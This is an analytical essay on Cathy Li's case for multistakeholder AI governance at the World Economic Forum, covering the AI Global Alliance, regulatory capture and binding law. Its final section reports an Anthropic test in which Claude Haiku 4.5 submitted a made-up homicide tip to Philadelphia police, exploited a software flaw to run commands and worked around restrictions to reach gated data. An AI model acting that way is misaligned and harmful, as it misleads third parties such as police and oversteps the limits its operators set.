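# Cathy Li's case for governing AI through governments, companies, academia and civil society together

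## Who Cathy Li is and what multistakeholder governance means

Cathy Li heads the Centre for AI Excellence at the World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Swiss-based membership organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting. Since 2023 she has argued in articles, speeches and interviews that companies, governments, academics and civil society should govern artificial intelligence together, an approach usually called multistakeholder governance. She also oversees the AI Global Alliance (the Alliance), which tries to practise this approach. The Forum launched it in June 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance.

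Li came to AI policy from advertising and media. Her World Economic Forum profile, *Cathy Li*, says she was a partner at GroupM, the media investment arm of the advertising group WPP, and held senior posts elsewhere in WPP in digital strategy, data and financial communications, working in London, New York and Beijing. She has an MBA from Columbia Business School. She joined the Forum in 2018, became its head of AI, data and metaverse, and now runs the Centre for AI Excellence and sits on the Executive Committee. In late 2024 she described her remit to the technology news site The Innovator, in its *Interview Of The Week*, as "everything about digital technology, from content to protocol". It included AI, data policy, online safety and digital public infrastructure.

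### What the Forum is

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971. It is a private, not-for-profit foundation under Swiss law, based in Geneva. Most people know it for its annual meeting in Davos, which brought together nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries in January 2026. It also has 11 centres that work on particular subjects all year, including Li's.

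The World Economic Forum gets its money largely from the organisations that take part in it. The accounts in its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) refer to membership, partnership and registration income, and to donations. The Forum counted a record 973 partners that year. Most are large companies, and some build the AI systems that Li wants governed.

The World Economic Forum cannot make law, fine a company, license a model or bind a government, and it does not claim to. It describes its role as "to facilitate shared understanding", and in its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) it professed full respect for the "essential role" of governments and international organisations. So anything the Alliance publishes takes effect only if a government writes it into law or a company decides to follow it.

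### Multistakeholder governance and the alternatives

Multistakeholder governance means that companies, governments, academics and civil society make rules or guidance together through a shared body, instead of governments doing so alone. Li more often uses the phrase "public-private collaboration", meaning joint work by governments and companies on a public problem. She uses it to describe the core of multistakeholder governance, with academics and civil society groups in supporting roles.

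The boundaries are blurry in practice, because legislators consult companies, which also follow what legislators are doing. A workable way to draw them is to ask who must agree to a text before it is final.

Legislatures decide what becomes law, as with the European Union's AI Act. (The EU is a bloc of states, but the Act applies within its territory as a single state's law would.) On 14 June 2023, one day before the Alliance's launch, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act. According to the World Economic Forum's *Europe introduces first-ever AI rules* (2023), Parliament wanted to ban AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to make systems like ChatGPT disclose that their output is AI-generated. Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states. Companies could lobby at every stage, but they had no vote, and they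 could not opt out of the Act once it became law in 2024.

Agreements between states need only the consent of governments. In the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023, governments negotiated common principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. The code is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty unless a country makes it law.

Under self-regulation, a company sets its own rules. For example, in September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions on its own training and release of more capable models. Anthropic can change the policy without anyone else's agreement.

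A multistakeholder body needs people from government, companies, academia and civil society to at least acquiesce to its decisions. This is attractive because a text that both companies and governments have accepted should be easier to carry out. But the definition only covers who takes part. Unlike a parliament's rules, it doesn't establish who decides when participants disagree, or what happens to one who agrees to guidance and then ignores it.

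### From a San Francisco summit to the Alliance

The Alliance grew out of a meeting about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and other content. The Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosted it with AI Commons, a non-profit, on 26–28 April 2023 at the Centre's offices in San Francisco's Presidio. According to the World Economic Forum's subsequent press release, *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the aim was to produce practical recommendations for people in research, industry, policy and regulation. The co-chairs were Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons.

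In June 2023 the World Economic Forum published *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*, a set of 30 recommendations. More than 100 people took part in the panels and working sessions where, by the Forum's account, participants reached consensus on them. Li appears to have been one of four Forum staff who wrote up the document. The contributors include Singapore's communications minister, a US State Department official, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and ByteDance. Roughly half of the listed contributors worked for companies. Far fewer came from civil society groups, including The Future Society and the Center for Humane Technology.

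Sixteen of the recommendations concern development and release, including shared terminology, testing against benchmarks, red teams that probe a system for weaknesses, and ways to trace AI-generated content to its origin. Five concern open research and international cooperation, including a common registry of models and tools and a "global AI governance initiative" that policy-makers should consider setting up. The last nine concern social progress. They include AI literacy and expertise inside governments, computing power for researchers, access in developing countries, and datasets for underrepresented languages.

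The recommendations differ a great deal in how much they demand. The third asks developers to do little more than join discussions about human values. The thirteenth is much stronger. It says policy-makers and businesses should create a step-by-step review of AI products, before and after release, comparable to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing, with an independent auditor or international agency in charge. A group that included so many company employees endorsed something close to product approval, which shows that such bodies can produce more than platitudes. But the wording is weaker where licensing would begin to constrain somebody, saying only that certification or licensing "could be used" to limit risks.

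The World Economic Forum launched the Alliance on 15 June 2023 to "formulate and implement practical recommendations" for the design, development and deployment of generative AI (World Economic Forum, 2023). The press release quoted four outside supporters, all executives of technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM). This shows whose endorsement the Forum wanted to display, but it is weak evidence about who will do the work.

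Why start another body? Speaking that month on the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos*, Li conceded that plenty of alliances and initiatives already existed, and said that this one "could be much more action-oriented". She set out the three original workstreams:

- Safe systems and technologies: robust and secure AI systems, with shared benchmarks and ways of evaluating them.
- Applications and transformation: the use of AI inside companies and public bodies, with attention to bias, transparency and long-term social goals. The Forum first labelled these applications "sustainable" and by January 2024 "responsible".
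- Resilient governance and regulation: work with regulators and policy-makers on ethical frameworks and on regulatory measures specific to generative AI.

A second San Francisco summit followed in November 2023, and in January 2024 each workstream produced its first paper. Li (2024) introduced them in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*. The safety group proposed a framework for spotting risks early in a model's life and dividing responsibility for them. The applications group advised companies to judge generative AI one use at a time. The governance group compared national approaches and called for international standards, so that rules would not fragment from country to country. IBM Consulting worked with the first two groups and Accenture with the third. Both firms sell AI services to the kind of organisation the papers advise.

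By then, Li wrote, the Alliance had brought together over 200 organisations and thought leaders. In late 2024 she told The Innovator that it had over 390 organisations, including OpenAI, and that the Forum had invited more than 30 governments to join the work. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, whose timeline runs to June 2026, lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations. In November 2026 the Alliance's home page, the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, listed over 600 organisations and 1,200 individual members, so either the Alliance grew quickly over the summer or the two pages count differently. By either page's count, the number of organisations has at least doubled since early 2024. This is good evidence that organisations want to take part, but it doesn't show that they or anyone else act on the Alliance's recommendations.

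### The position in its first full form

Within days of the launch, Li and a Forum colleague, managing director Jeremy Jurgens, published the argument for it in *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (Li and Jurgens, 2023). They first list worries about generative AI: job losses, malicious use, systems misaligned with human values, disputes over intellectual property, and a wider digital divide. They write that governance frameworks are needed soon to address these. They then make three claims that Li has kept to since.

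The first is that governance should be joint. Li and Jurgens list efforts by the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7, the G20 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, as well as national approaches that range from industry self-regulation to formal rules. They call these promising, "but alone they are not enough". They argue that generative AI is developing so fast and reaching so far that dealing with it "requires global public-private collaboration". They do not want to replace these efforts, and say the Alliance builds on existing frameworks and will help policy-makers develop regulatory measures.

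Second, Li and Jurgens claim that governance frameworks should strike "a delicate balance" between using the technology's potential and safeguarding ethical considerations, so that innovation thrives while risks stay small. They do not say whether innovation or safety should give way when the two conflict.

The third claim, about inclusion, was the least detailed in June 2023. Li and Jurgens warn that generative AI could spread opportunities and resources unequally, and they want the Alliance to champion equity, but they don't explicitly mention developing countries. Seven months later, Li wrote that advanced AI might widen the gap in access for the Global South and called for a worldwide coalition to address it.

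A person could share the aims of balance and inclusion while thinking that parliaments and treaties are the way to reach them. Joint governance is a separate claim about method, and the 2023 article argues for it only briefly. Speed and reach are real difficulties for a legislature, but Li and Jurgens do not explain why including companies would solve them. They also do not explain exactly what the existing initiatives lack, and several of those initiatives already consulted industry.

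### Which texts carry Li's own views

Evidence of Li's position has to come from her own signed articles, speeches, podcasts and interviews. The Forum attaches a notice to signed articles on its site saying that the views are the author's alone.

Li oversees the programme that produces the Alliance's reports and often introduces them in public, but working groups write them. She told The Innovator that more than 110 people from 27 countries had worked on one white paper, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, in 2024. According to the World Economic Forum's standard disclaimer, as it appears in its 2024–2025 annual report, the findings result from a collaborative process and need not represent the views of the Forum or of all its members. A statement in such a report is therefore not necessarily Li's opinion. The same is true of the Presidio Recommendations, even if Li helped to write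 them, because they record what a hundred people could agree on.

Press releases fall somewhere in between. When the World Economic Forum (2024) quoted Li calling the Alliance "uniquely positioned" to widen access to AI resources, she was speaking as its head. Even the signed and spoken texts contain some institutional prose. The launch announcement describes the Alliance as combining private-sector knowledge, public-sector governance and civil society objectives. Almost the same wording appears in the article with Jurgens and in Li's answers on *Radio Davos*, and it is hard to tell whether such passages express her own convictions or the official position.

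## Why Li wants companies and governments to govern AI together

Li has never laid out her case for joint governance as a formal argument, but four claims recur in what she wrote and said between June 2023 and late 2024:

1. AI moves faster than regulators. In November 2023 Li, in *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*, wrote that regulatory regimes were "struggling to keep up".
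2. The people who build and use AI hold the knowledge that workable rules need. Li (2023), in *Cathy Li's address to the AI Leadership Summit*, told an Australian audience that December that "proximity to industry and technology makers is imperative" to realistic solutions.
3. AI reaches every sector, so no single group sees all of its effects. Li told The Innovator that rule-making has to involve everyone who uses AI, "and that's literally everyone these days".
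4. Declarations are necessary but do not put themselves into practice. "The real work lies in the action that follows", Li wrote in the November article, and she offered the Alliance as that action.

Li concluded in the Australian speech that AI governance "will need to be tackled by public and private sectors together". The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a white paper whose foreword Li co-signed, makes the stronger claim that governments "cannot independently ensure" good governance of generative AI, because companies, academics and civil society groups "hold key puzzle pieces".

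Each of the four claims is at least partly true. They support rather less than the conclusion, though.

### What the four claims support

The speed of AI development is a reason to make rules faster, but a joint body isn't obviously faster than a legislature. The Alliance started in June 2023 and published its main paper on governance sixteen months later. In the same period, the European Union took its AI Act from Parliament's negotiating position to a law in force. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Alliance, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and the Alliance had already published a shorter governance paper in January 2024. But the Alliance's paper was advice, so any government that wanted to act on it still had to go through its own procedures.

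Li's point about speed is stronger when it is about information. She told The Innovator that a new technology typically brings a "6-month to 12-month information black box", and she recommended the Alliance to officials as "a shortcut" through it. This is a good reason for officials to talk to developers early and often.

Li's argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge, which is ambiguous. If companies know things that regulators don't, regulators need to learn those things from them. They can do this by consulting companies, requiring them to disclose information, inspecting them, or hiring their former employees. None of these methods gives a company any say over the final text.

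Li needs a further premise to show that companies' knowledge justifies giving them a share in decisions. One possibility is that companies will reveal more if they have influence over the result. The white paper notes that companies may hesitate to share their models for fear of losing trade secrets or incurring liability. It suggests a "safe harbour", or legal protection for those who share, which a government can grant without giving up any control over its rules. Another possibility is that people comply better with rules they have agreed to. This is nearly true by definition for voluntary guidance, since a company that rejects the guidance won't follow it. Binding regulation doesn't depend on the consent of the company it binds, although cooperation makes enforcement cheaper.

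So the case for sharing decisions is good for guidance but weak for law, a distinction Li doesn't draw. She told The Innovator that governments should create "formal channels" through which companies can "co-develop flexible and adaptive regulatory frameworks", and that knowledge-sharing would help regulations "align with industry needs". "Co-develop" could mean anything from submitting evidence to negotiating the wording. In the white paper's foreword, Li and her co-signatory, Arnab Chakraborty of the consultancy Accenture, describe the Alliance as "a sounding board for policy-makers", which is an adviser's role. If she means only this, her premises support it well, but governments would still make the decisions.

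AI's broad effects are a reason for broad participation, but not for favouring companies in particular. If anything, they strengthen the case for including patients, teachers, artists and others who live with AI systems that somebody else chose. They also aren't an argument against relying on parliaments, which exist to represent people across every sector.

Li's complaint about declarations fits only some of the initiatives she was discussing. Her November 2023 article lists the G7's code for developers and the Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States, China, the EU and others agreed to work together on responsible AI. But it also lists an executive order by US President Joe Biden and the EU's AI Act, which was then in its final negotiations and was always meant to be more than a declaration.

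The Alliance, however, can only make recommendations. The World Economic Forum's timeline of the Alliance's work from June 2023 to June 2026 has fourteen entries. Eleven announce publications, and the other three are the launch and two gatherings. No entry records a law or company policy that adopted a recommendation. The Alliance's publications have no more force than declarations, but they are more detailed and often more usable. The 2024 white paper, for example, shows a government which of its existing laws generative AI is likely to strain. The Forum's wider network has sometimes helped make policy. On the Forum's *Radio Davos* in June 2023, Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, credited the Forum and its affiliated centre in Rwanda with helping to put together the country's national AI policy, but that work predates the Alliance.

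### How the Alliance wrote its 2024 white paper

The white paper on governing generative AI is the best available example of how the Alliance works. Its working group supplied over 700 written comments, and the process included twenty one-on-one interviews and six community meetings. Li told The Innovator that the most important thing was for the community "to be able to drive consensus throughout this process".

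A smaller group did the drafting. The World Economic Forum names three lead authors, two from Accenture and one from the Forum. The acknowledgements also name 106 members of the working group, which gave "input and feedback on the drafts". About 48 of them worked for companies or trade bodies, 22 for universities and research institutes, 17 for governments and parliaments, and 14 for civil society groups. The rest came mainly from international organisations. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Tencent all had someone in the group, as did the Center for AI Safety, the Mozilla Foundation and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video.

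Li wants companies included because they are close to the technology, but well over half of the company members had job titles in law, public policy or government relations. These members can pass on what engineers tell them, and they know better than engineers what a rule would cost to follow. But companies also employ such people to influence regulation.

Still, the white paper doesn't read like a lobbying document. It says that market-driven objectives "may not always align with public interest outcomes". It warns that a few foundation models, the large general systems on which others build products, concentrate power and create single points of failure. It also tells governments not to copy the tech industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. The 700 comments probably contributed to this, but nobody outside the process can check, because the paper includes neither the comments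 nor an account of how the lead authors dealt with them.

### Copyright and the limits of consensus

Asked about industry's concerns, Li told The Innovator that intellectual property and privacy had been the most contentious issues. She explained that countries see intellectual property differently depending on which of their industries are strong and how they have handled such questions in the past. On this account, the dispute is mostly a conflict of interests. For example, a novelist and an AI developer can agree on exactly how a model was trained and still disagree about whether the developer owes the novelist money.

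The white paper covers the dispute in a one-page box. It reports that supporters of licensing consider copying work from the internet for training without payment unlawful and harmful to competition. Developers reply that having to pay would hold back their models, put off investors and leave fewer competitors. The World Economic Forum asks governments for "regulatory clarity", for example on whether training counts as fair use, a common defence against copyright infringement claims. It doesn't say what the answer should be, but suggests that licensing schemes and tools that let creators opt out could help to set standards. The working group's named members include no organisation of authors, musicians or publishers.

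Consensus can settle some of this. Everyone gains from agreed terms and from a single technical signal that websites can use to tell AI developers to leave their contents alone. People may argue over which signal to choose, but almost any shared signal is better than ten different ones. Payment is different because the developer loses what the novelist gains. If a rule needs everyone's agreement, anyone who is better off without it can block it by doing nothing. A court or parliament can decide against one side, and the white paper seems to allow for this, since it leaves the decision to governments.

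When the Alliance began, Li said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that it might reach conclusions acceptable to a "hugely varied array of stakeholders", including big companies, small ones, governments, civil society and consumers. The Alliance fell short of that hope on copyright, where these groups agreed only that somebody else should decide.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies and civil society groups, had already run into the same problem with facial recognition. In February 2020 it published a guide to how these systems work. The Partnership's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) presented the guide as a "common language" for policy-makers, journalists and the public. But the coalition took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now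 resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It joined the Partnership with some reservations, arguing in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020, writing in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It complained that "radically differing views" had led to outputs that were no use for its own priorities.

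This is one member's account, and a coalition that includes companies was never likely to endorse a ban that some members opposed. Access Now also said it had learned from the other members. But its complaint about companies' behaviour is more serious, because Li's case for the Alliance depends on discussion leading to action, and Access Now reported that a year of discussion had changed little.

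### Regulatory capture

Critics of industry involvement worry most about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, says three conditions make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and concentrated resources. Li gives the first two as reasons to involve companies. The paper argues that policy-makers who recognise their ignorance seek help from experts, but that the dominant technology companies providing this expertise "are not disinterested". Li is right that regulators need to learn from companies, but depending on companies for knowledge also makes it hard for regulators to tell when a company is misleading them.

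For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest, and they call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" because regulators need the expertise. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but most worried that industry influence could lead to weak rules or none.

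The most common concern, raised in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policy-makers consider. Companies can do this by hosting workshops on which risks matter, or by promoting their own practices as the default standard. They can also steer a discussion into technical detail, where they know most and civil society groups struggle to follow. In nine interviews, experts raised the selective release of information. Companies can do all this in a body with no decision-making power, so the Alliance's advisory status doesn't protect it. However, Wei and colleagues studied the United States, not the Forum or Li.

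More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and looked for them in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and the narrative that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count shows that the tactics are widespread but doesn't measure how often they changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues point to calls for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between governments and industry, which is nearly the opposite of Li's advice.

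Defenders of joint governance can reply that excluding companies doesn't remove their influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would also be open to capture, and by many interests besides the technology industry. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, media companies and healthcare providers, all of whom can lobby. Lobbying figures also support Li's case. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies and trade bodies supplied about 45% of the named members of Li's working group. At least by headcount, civil society and academia are better represented in the group than in ordinary lobbying.

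How much influence companies gain from their numbers depends largely on safeguards. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and civil society, funding research independently of industry, and giving civil society access before anyone drafts a proposal. Li agrees that officials need training, but she told The Innovator that even working out which training they need, and who the real experts are, "is not a simple task". She gave that as her reason for sending them to the Alliance. It would help them keep up, but they would also be learning about AI in a forum where companies are the largest group. The white paper also suggests safeguards for governments, including term limits on advisory boards, disclosure of industry's role in research collaborations, and openness about how officials handle feedback. The Alliance could adopt the last of these itself by publishing the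 comments on its drafts.

### Who gets a seat

The white paper acknowledges that civil society groups' inclusion in AI governance is often limited "in numbers and in influence on decision-making", and that they tend to come in late. It recommends that the sectors be represented equally and that civil society have places from the start. The working group that produced this advice had more than three members from companies for every one from civil society.

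Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, thinks the multistakeholder model itself is flawed. *Multistakeholderism* (Gleckman, 2023) argues that companies and other founders hand-pick the members of multistakeholder bodies and then present them as representatives of whole groups. Calling everybody a "stakeholder" makes a government, a corporation and a charity look like equals, although only the government has public duties and legal responsibilities. The bodies have no common rules and no rules on conflicts of interest, and any member can leave. Gleckman's example is the Kimberley Process, in which the diamond industry, African mining states and campaigners set out to stop the trade in diamonds that fund wars. The main civil society groups eventually withdrew because, in his account, companies and mining states did not properly apply their own labelling rules.

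Gleckman criticises the Forum's model and doesn't name Li. His main target is a 2010 Forum report, the Global Redesign Initiative, which described intergovernmental institutions as "sometimes not the most crucial" part of global cooperation. Li takes a milder position, presenting the Alliance as an addition to the work of governments, so his charge that such bodies erode state sovereignty applies only weakly to her. His points about selection and accountability apply more directly. A company can put its name to the Alliance's work and then ignore the advice, with no penalty except perhaps some lost goodwill.

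The alliance also restricts entry. When The Innovator asked whether any company could join, Li replied, "To be part of the alliance you need to be a member," meaning a member of the Forum. She added that the Forum runs webinars for its digital members and tries to "democratize the knowledge". It also invites governments, civil society groups and academics.

Webinars tell outsiders what the Alliance has concluded without giving them a say in it. Invitations bring in people who would never pay for partnership, and a working group has to limit its membership to finish a paper. But the Forum decides whom to invite, and Gleckman objects to this kind of hand-picking. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with Li's own premise that AI concerns "literally everyone". A small company outside the Forum has no clear way to join, while its larger competitors get early information and regular contact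 with officials. An open call for written comments on drafts would fix part of this problem with little extra work.

### The Forum's earlier alliance

The Forum had tried something similar before. In *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, an article for the development news site Devex, Cheney (2021) reported that the Forum had launched the Global AI Action Alliance on 28 January 2021 to speed up the adoption of "inclusive, trustworthy, and transparent" AI. Its co-chairs were Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supported the alliance financially. The alliance planned a youth council, and Dhar said he would judge its success partly by whether it produced concrete projects within the first year.

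The World Economic Forum does not appear to have published an account of what the 2021 alliance achieved, or when and why it stopped. The Forum's timeline for the present Alliance starts in June 2023 and doesn't mention it. When Li suggested that month that the new body could do more than existing ones, she could also have compared it with the Forum's own previous attempt. Some of the network carried over. IBM backed both bodies, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the Forum's AI work in 2021, was a member of the 2024 working group as head of an advisory firm.

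Other joint bodies have also been short-lived. Gleckman says that none of the partnerships announced at the UN's 2002 development summit in Johannesburg lasted more than three years, and that none is known to have produced confirmed results. The present Alliance has already lasted more than three years. Dhar's test of concrete projects would be a better measure than age, but the Alliance's timeline mostly lists reports.

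## Balancing innovation with safety, and the place of binding law

In *Shaping the future of AI through international collaboration and ethical standards*, an article for the Australian think tank CEDA, Li wrote that policy-makers have to balance the "economic and social opportunities" of AI with its potential risks. Almost nobody would disagree with that, so her position depends on which opportunities and risks she includes.

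### Risks and costs

Li told The Innovator that with older AI you know the input and can predict the output, but that nobody really knows "how the black box inside the large language models works". This makes it hard to trace an output back to the data behind it. She also asked how to divide responsibility between the company that produces a model and the one that builds an application on it. In early 2024, she had said in ET Edge Insights' *From short-term risks to long-term impacts, WEF's Cathy Li discusses AI governance* that criminals could use AI to attack digital systems, and that in the longer term people might not fully understand a very powerful technology.

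She was more relaxed elsewhere in the same interview. "We invent the tools, so we know how to make them safe," she said, comparing AI with the printing press and the internet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is a black box. People can test a system and restrict its use without knowing how it works, but inventing it doesn't mean they know how to make it safe.

Li told The Innovator that industry leaders fear "overly strict or fragmented regulations", which could raise compliance costs, slow adoption and make their companies less competitive. They also dislike uncertainty, especially about liability. She gave no figures and presented these as industry's concerns, not her own.

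These complaints need different remedies. A company that has to follow thirty national rulebooks would benefit from a single one, even a demanding one. A legislature or court can end uncertainty about liability by settling who is liable. Only the complaint about strictness is an argument for asking less of companies. Much of what Li reports from industry therefore supports clearer and more uniform law, which doesn't require trading safety for innovation.

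Innovation and safety still conflict in some cases. For example, a six-month test before release delays a useful product as well as a dangerous one. Li offers no rule for resolving these conflicts. She does not say, for instance, which harms are bad enough to justify delay or who has to prove that a system is safe.

### The three pillars of the 2024 white paper

Li's CEDA article summarises the Alliance's white paper on generative AI as three strategies: apply and repair existing law, involve the whole of society, and prepare for change.

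AI already falls under many laws, some of which conflict. Data protection law requires a bank to collect as little personal information as it can, while rules against money laundering require it to investigate its clients thoroughly. The World Economic Forum asks governments to resolve such conflicts before they write new AI laws. It also wants them to allocate responsibility according to each company's control, influence and resources, and to limit exemptions that let some companies avoid safeguards. It suggests that governments consider expanding the role of existing regulators before they create an AI agency.

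Parts of this first pillar are demanding. The white paper recommends that policy-makers set standards for market entry and procedures for changes after approval, and require that AI outputs be traceable to their origins. Traceability is difficult because of the opacity that Li describes. A developer can record which version of a model produced a sentence, but finding the training documents that led to it is much harder.

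The second pillar covers the joint work that Li favours and ways to influence companies without regulating them. Governments could offer tax incentives for responsible practices or prefer suppliers that can demonstrate them. They could also examine whether to require organisations to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on responsible AI, which would be compulsory, unlike the other measures.

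The third pillar is adaptive regulation, meaning rules that governments design to be revised as the technology changes. Officials would monitor new capabilities, work through several possible scenarios, and test rules in sandboxes, which are supervised trials before wide release. In the most precise version, which the white paper calls "complex adaptive regulations", lawmakers set goals, measures of success and thresholds for change in advance. For instance, a legislature might exempt small developers from a testing requirement until their products cause a set number of serious incidents.

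This would make Li's idea of balance more concrete, because everyone would know beforehand what evidence would justify tightening or loosening a rule. But neither Li nor the white paper proposes a threshold. Without one, "adaptive" can mean that a rule is always open to renegotiation, which favours whoever can afford to attend every round. The white paper does warn that agility should not weaken oversight, the separation of powers or human rights.

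### Open and closed models

Anyone can download and modify an open model, while a closed model's developer controls access to it. Li didn't choose between the two when she spoke to ET Edge Insights. She said openness lets more people use and improve AI, which she thought would make it safer in the long run, but also lets bad actors get hold of it. Closed models are easier to control but could concentrate power in a few companies.

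When the interviewer asked about the EU's exemption for open-source models, Li replied that "open source isn't included in the regulations" for now, and later that it "doesn't have to follow all the big rules". Her second answer is much closer to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Article 2 exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans, or have to meet its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Article 53 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Open models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk do not get this exemption.

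Li also likened the EU's rules to the US executive order on AI. That comparison is weaker now, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the EU's AI Act is still law.

### What Li says about law

Li wants binding regulation. She told ET Edge Insights that one of the Alliance's aims was to have "rules and regulations in place to keep everything in check". She also called for a harmonised approach, telling The Innovator that she didn't want "pockets of robust regulation" while other places were "a sort of Wild West".

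But countries could harmonise at a high or low level of protection. Li's Wild West remark suggests that she wants weak regimes strengthened, while the companies she quotes would presumably be happy with looser rules in strict countries. The white paper recommends common standards and ways of managing risk but would let each country decide how much risk to tolerate and what counts as "high-risk". This is easier to agree on than a single global rule, but it also leaves room for weak regimes.

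Li's public-private collaboration could supplement law by dealing with matters that statutes don't cover, or help governments write better statutes. It could also substitute for law, if governments decide that voluntary guidance makes legislation unnecessary.

Most of what Li has said fits the view that cooperation prepares the way for binding law. She wants formal channels through which companies help to develop regulations, and the white paper's foreword offers regulators "a clear roadmap". The white paper also supports using cooperation to supplement law. It recommends that governments use tools "beyond regulations" and describes technical standards as useful while regulation is still under way. Her statements conflict with the view that cooperation should replace law. Someone who wanted to avoid law is unlikely to complain about a Wild West or co-sign a foreword that treats the EU's Act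 as "a precedent for comprehensive AI regulation".

Guidance could still end up replacing binding law, even if Li doesn't intend it to. Reviewing existing law before adding to it is sensible, but the white paper sets no deadline for the review. A government that would rather not legislate could review, consult and run sandboxes for years, citing the Alliance's advice throughout. Li doesn't say at what point she would conclude that guidance has failed and governments should compel companies to act.

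It is also unclear which strong measures Li would support. In the CEDA article, the foreword, the two interviews and her review of 2025, she neither endorses nor rejects licensing of AI developers, mandatory audits, a pause in development or a binding treaty, and her silence is not evidence that she opposes them. The body of the white paper encourages independent audits and calls for "treaties or other norm-building mechanisms" to prohibit specific forms of generative AI, but the working group wrote that text.

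### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering, are a good test of how much guidance can achieve. In the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (March 2026), Li and her Forum colleague Benjamin Larsen recommended that humans approve tasks with serious consequences, that access be segmented so no single agent can reach every critical system, and that organisations log and evaluate what agents do. They warned that ambiguous instructions could lead an agent to take unintended actions.

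Something similar happened four months later, on 18 July, during an automated Anthropic test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

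The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

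Anthropic published the case two days later, with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

Li and Larsen's advice would probably have helped. If Anthropic had required human approval before the model submitted any form, a person would have seen the tip first. Requiring approval only for "consequential" tasks might not have worked, because the test chose pages at random, so someone would have had to recognise in advance that a police form was consequential. Restricting access, for instance by testing on copies of websites, would have been more reliable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all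 its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It evidently also kept a log, since it could quote the message months later, but logging would have prevented little unless someone checked the log promptly.

The advice is less useful to the police. Li and Larsen write for organisations that use agents, and worry that responsibility can become diffuse when several companies supply the parts. In this case, Anthropic alone was responsible because it built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test. The difficulty was that an outsider who had never agreed to take part needed to know what had happened. Anthropic did eventually tell the outsider, apparently without being legally required to. Guidance can recommend that developers tell such people quickly, but only law can oblige an unwilling developer to do so.

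Existing law would not necessarily have done so either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than 81 days, but California's definition centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A false tip in a spam folder almost certainly doesn't qualify. The reports also go to state authorities, not to whoever was affected. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so if Anthropic took weeks to notice the tip, they would not have shortened that delay.

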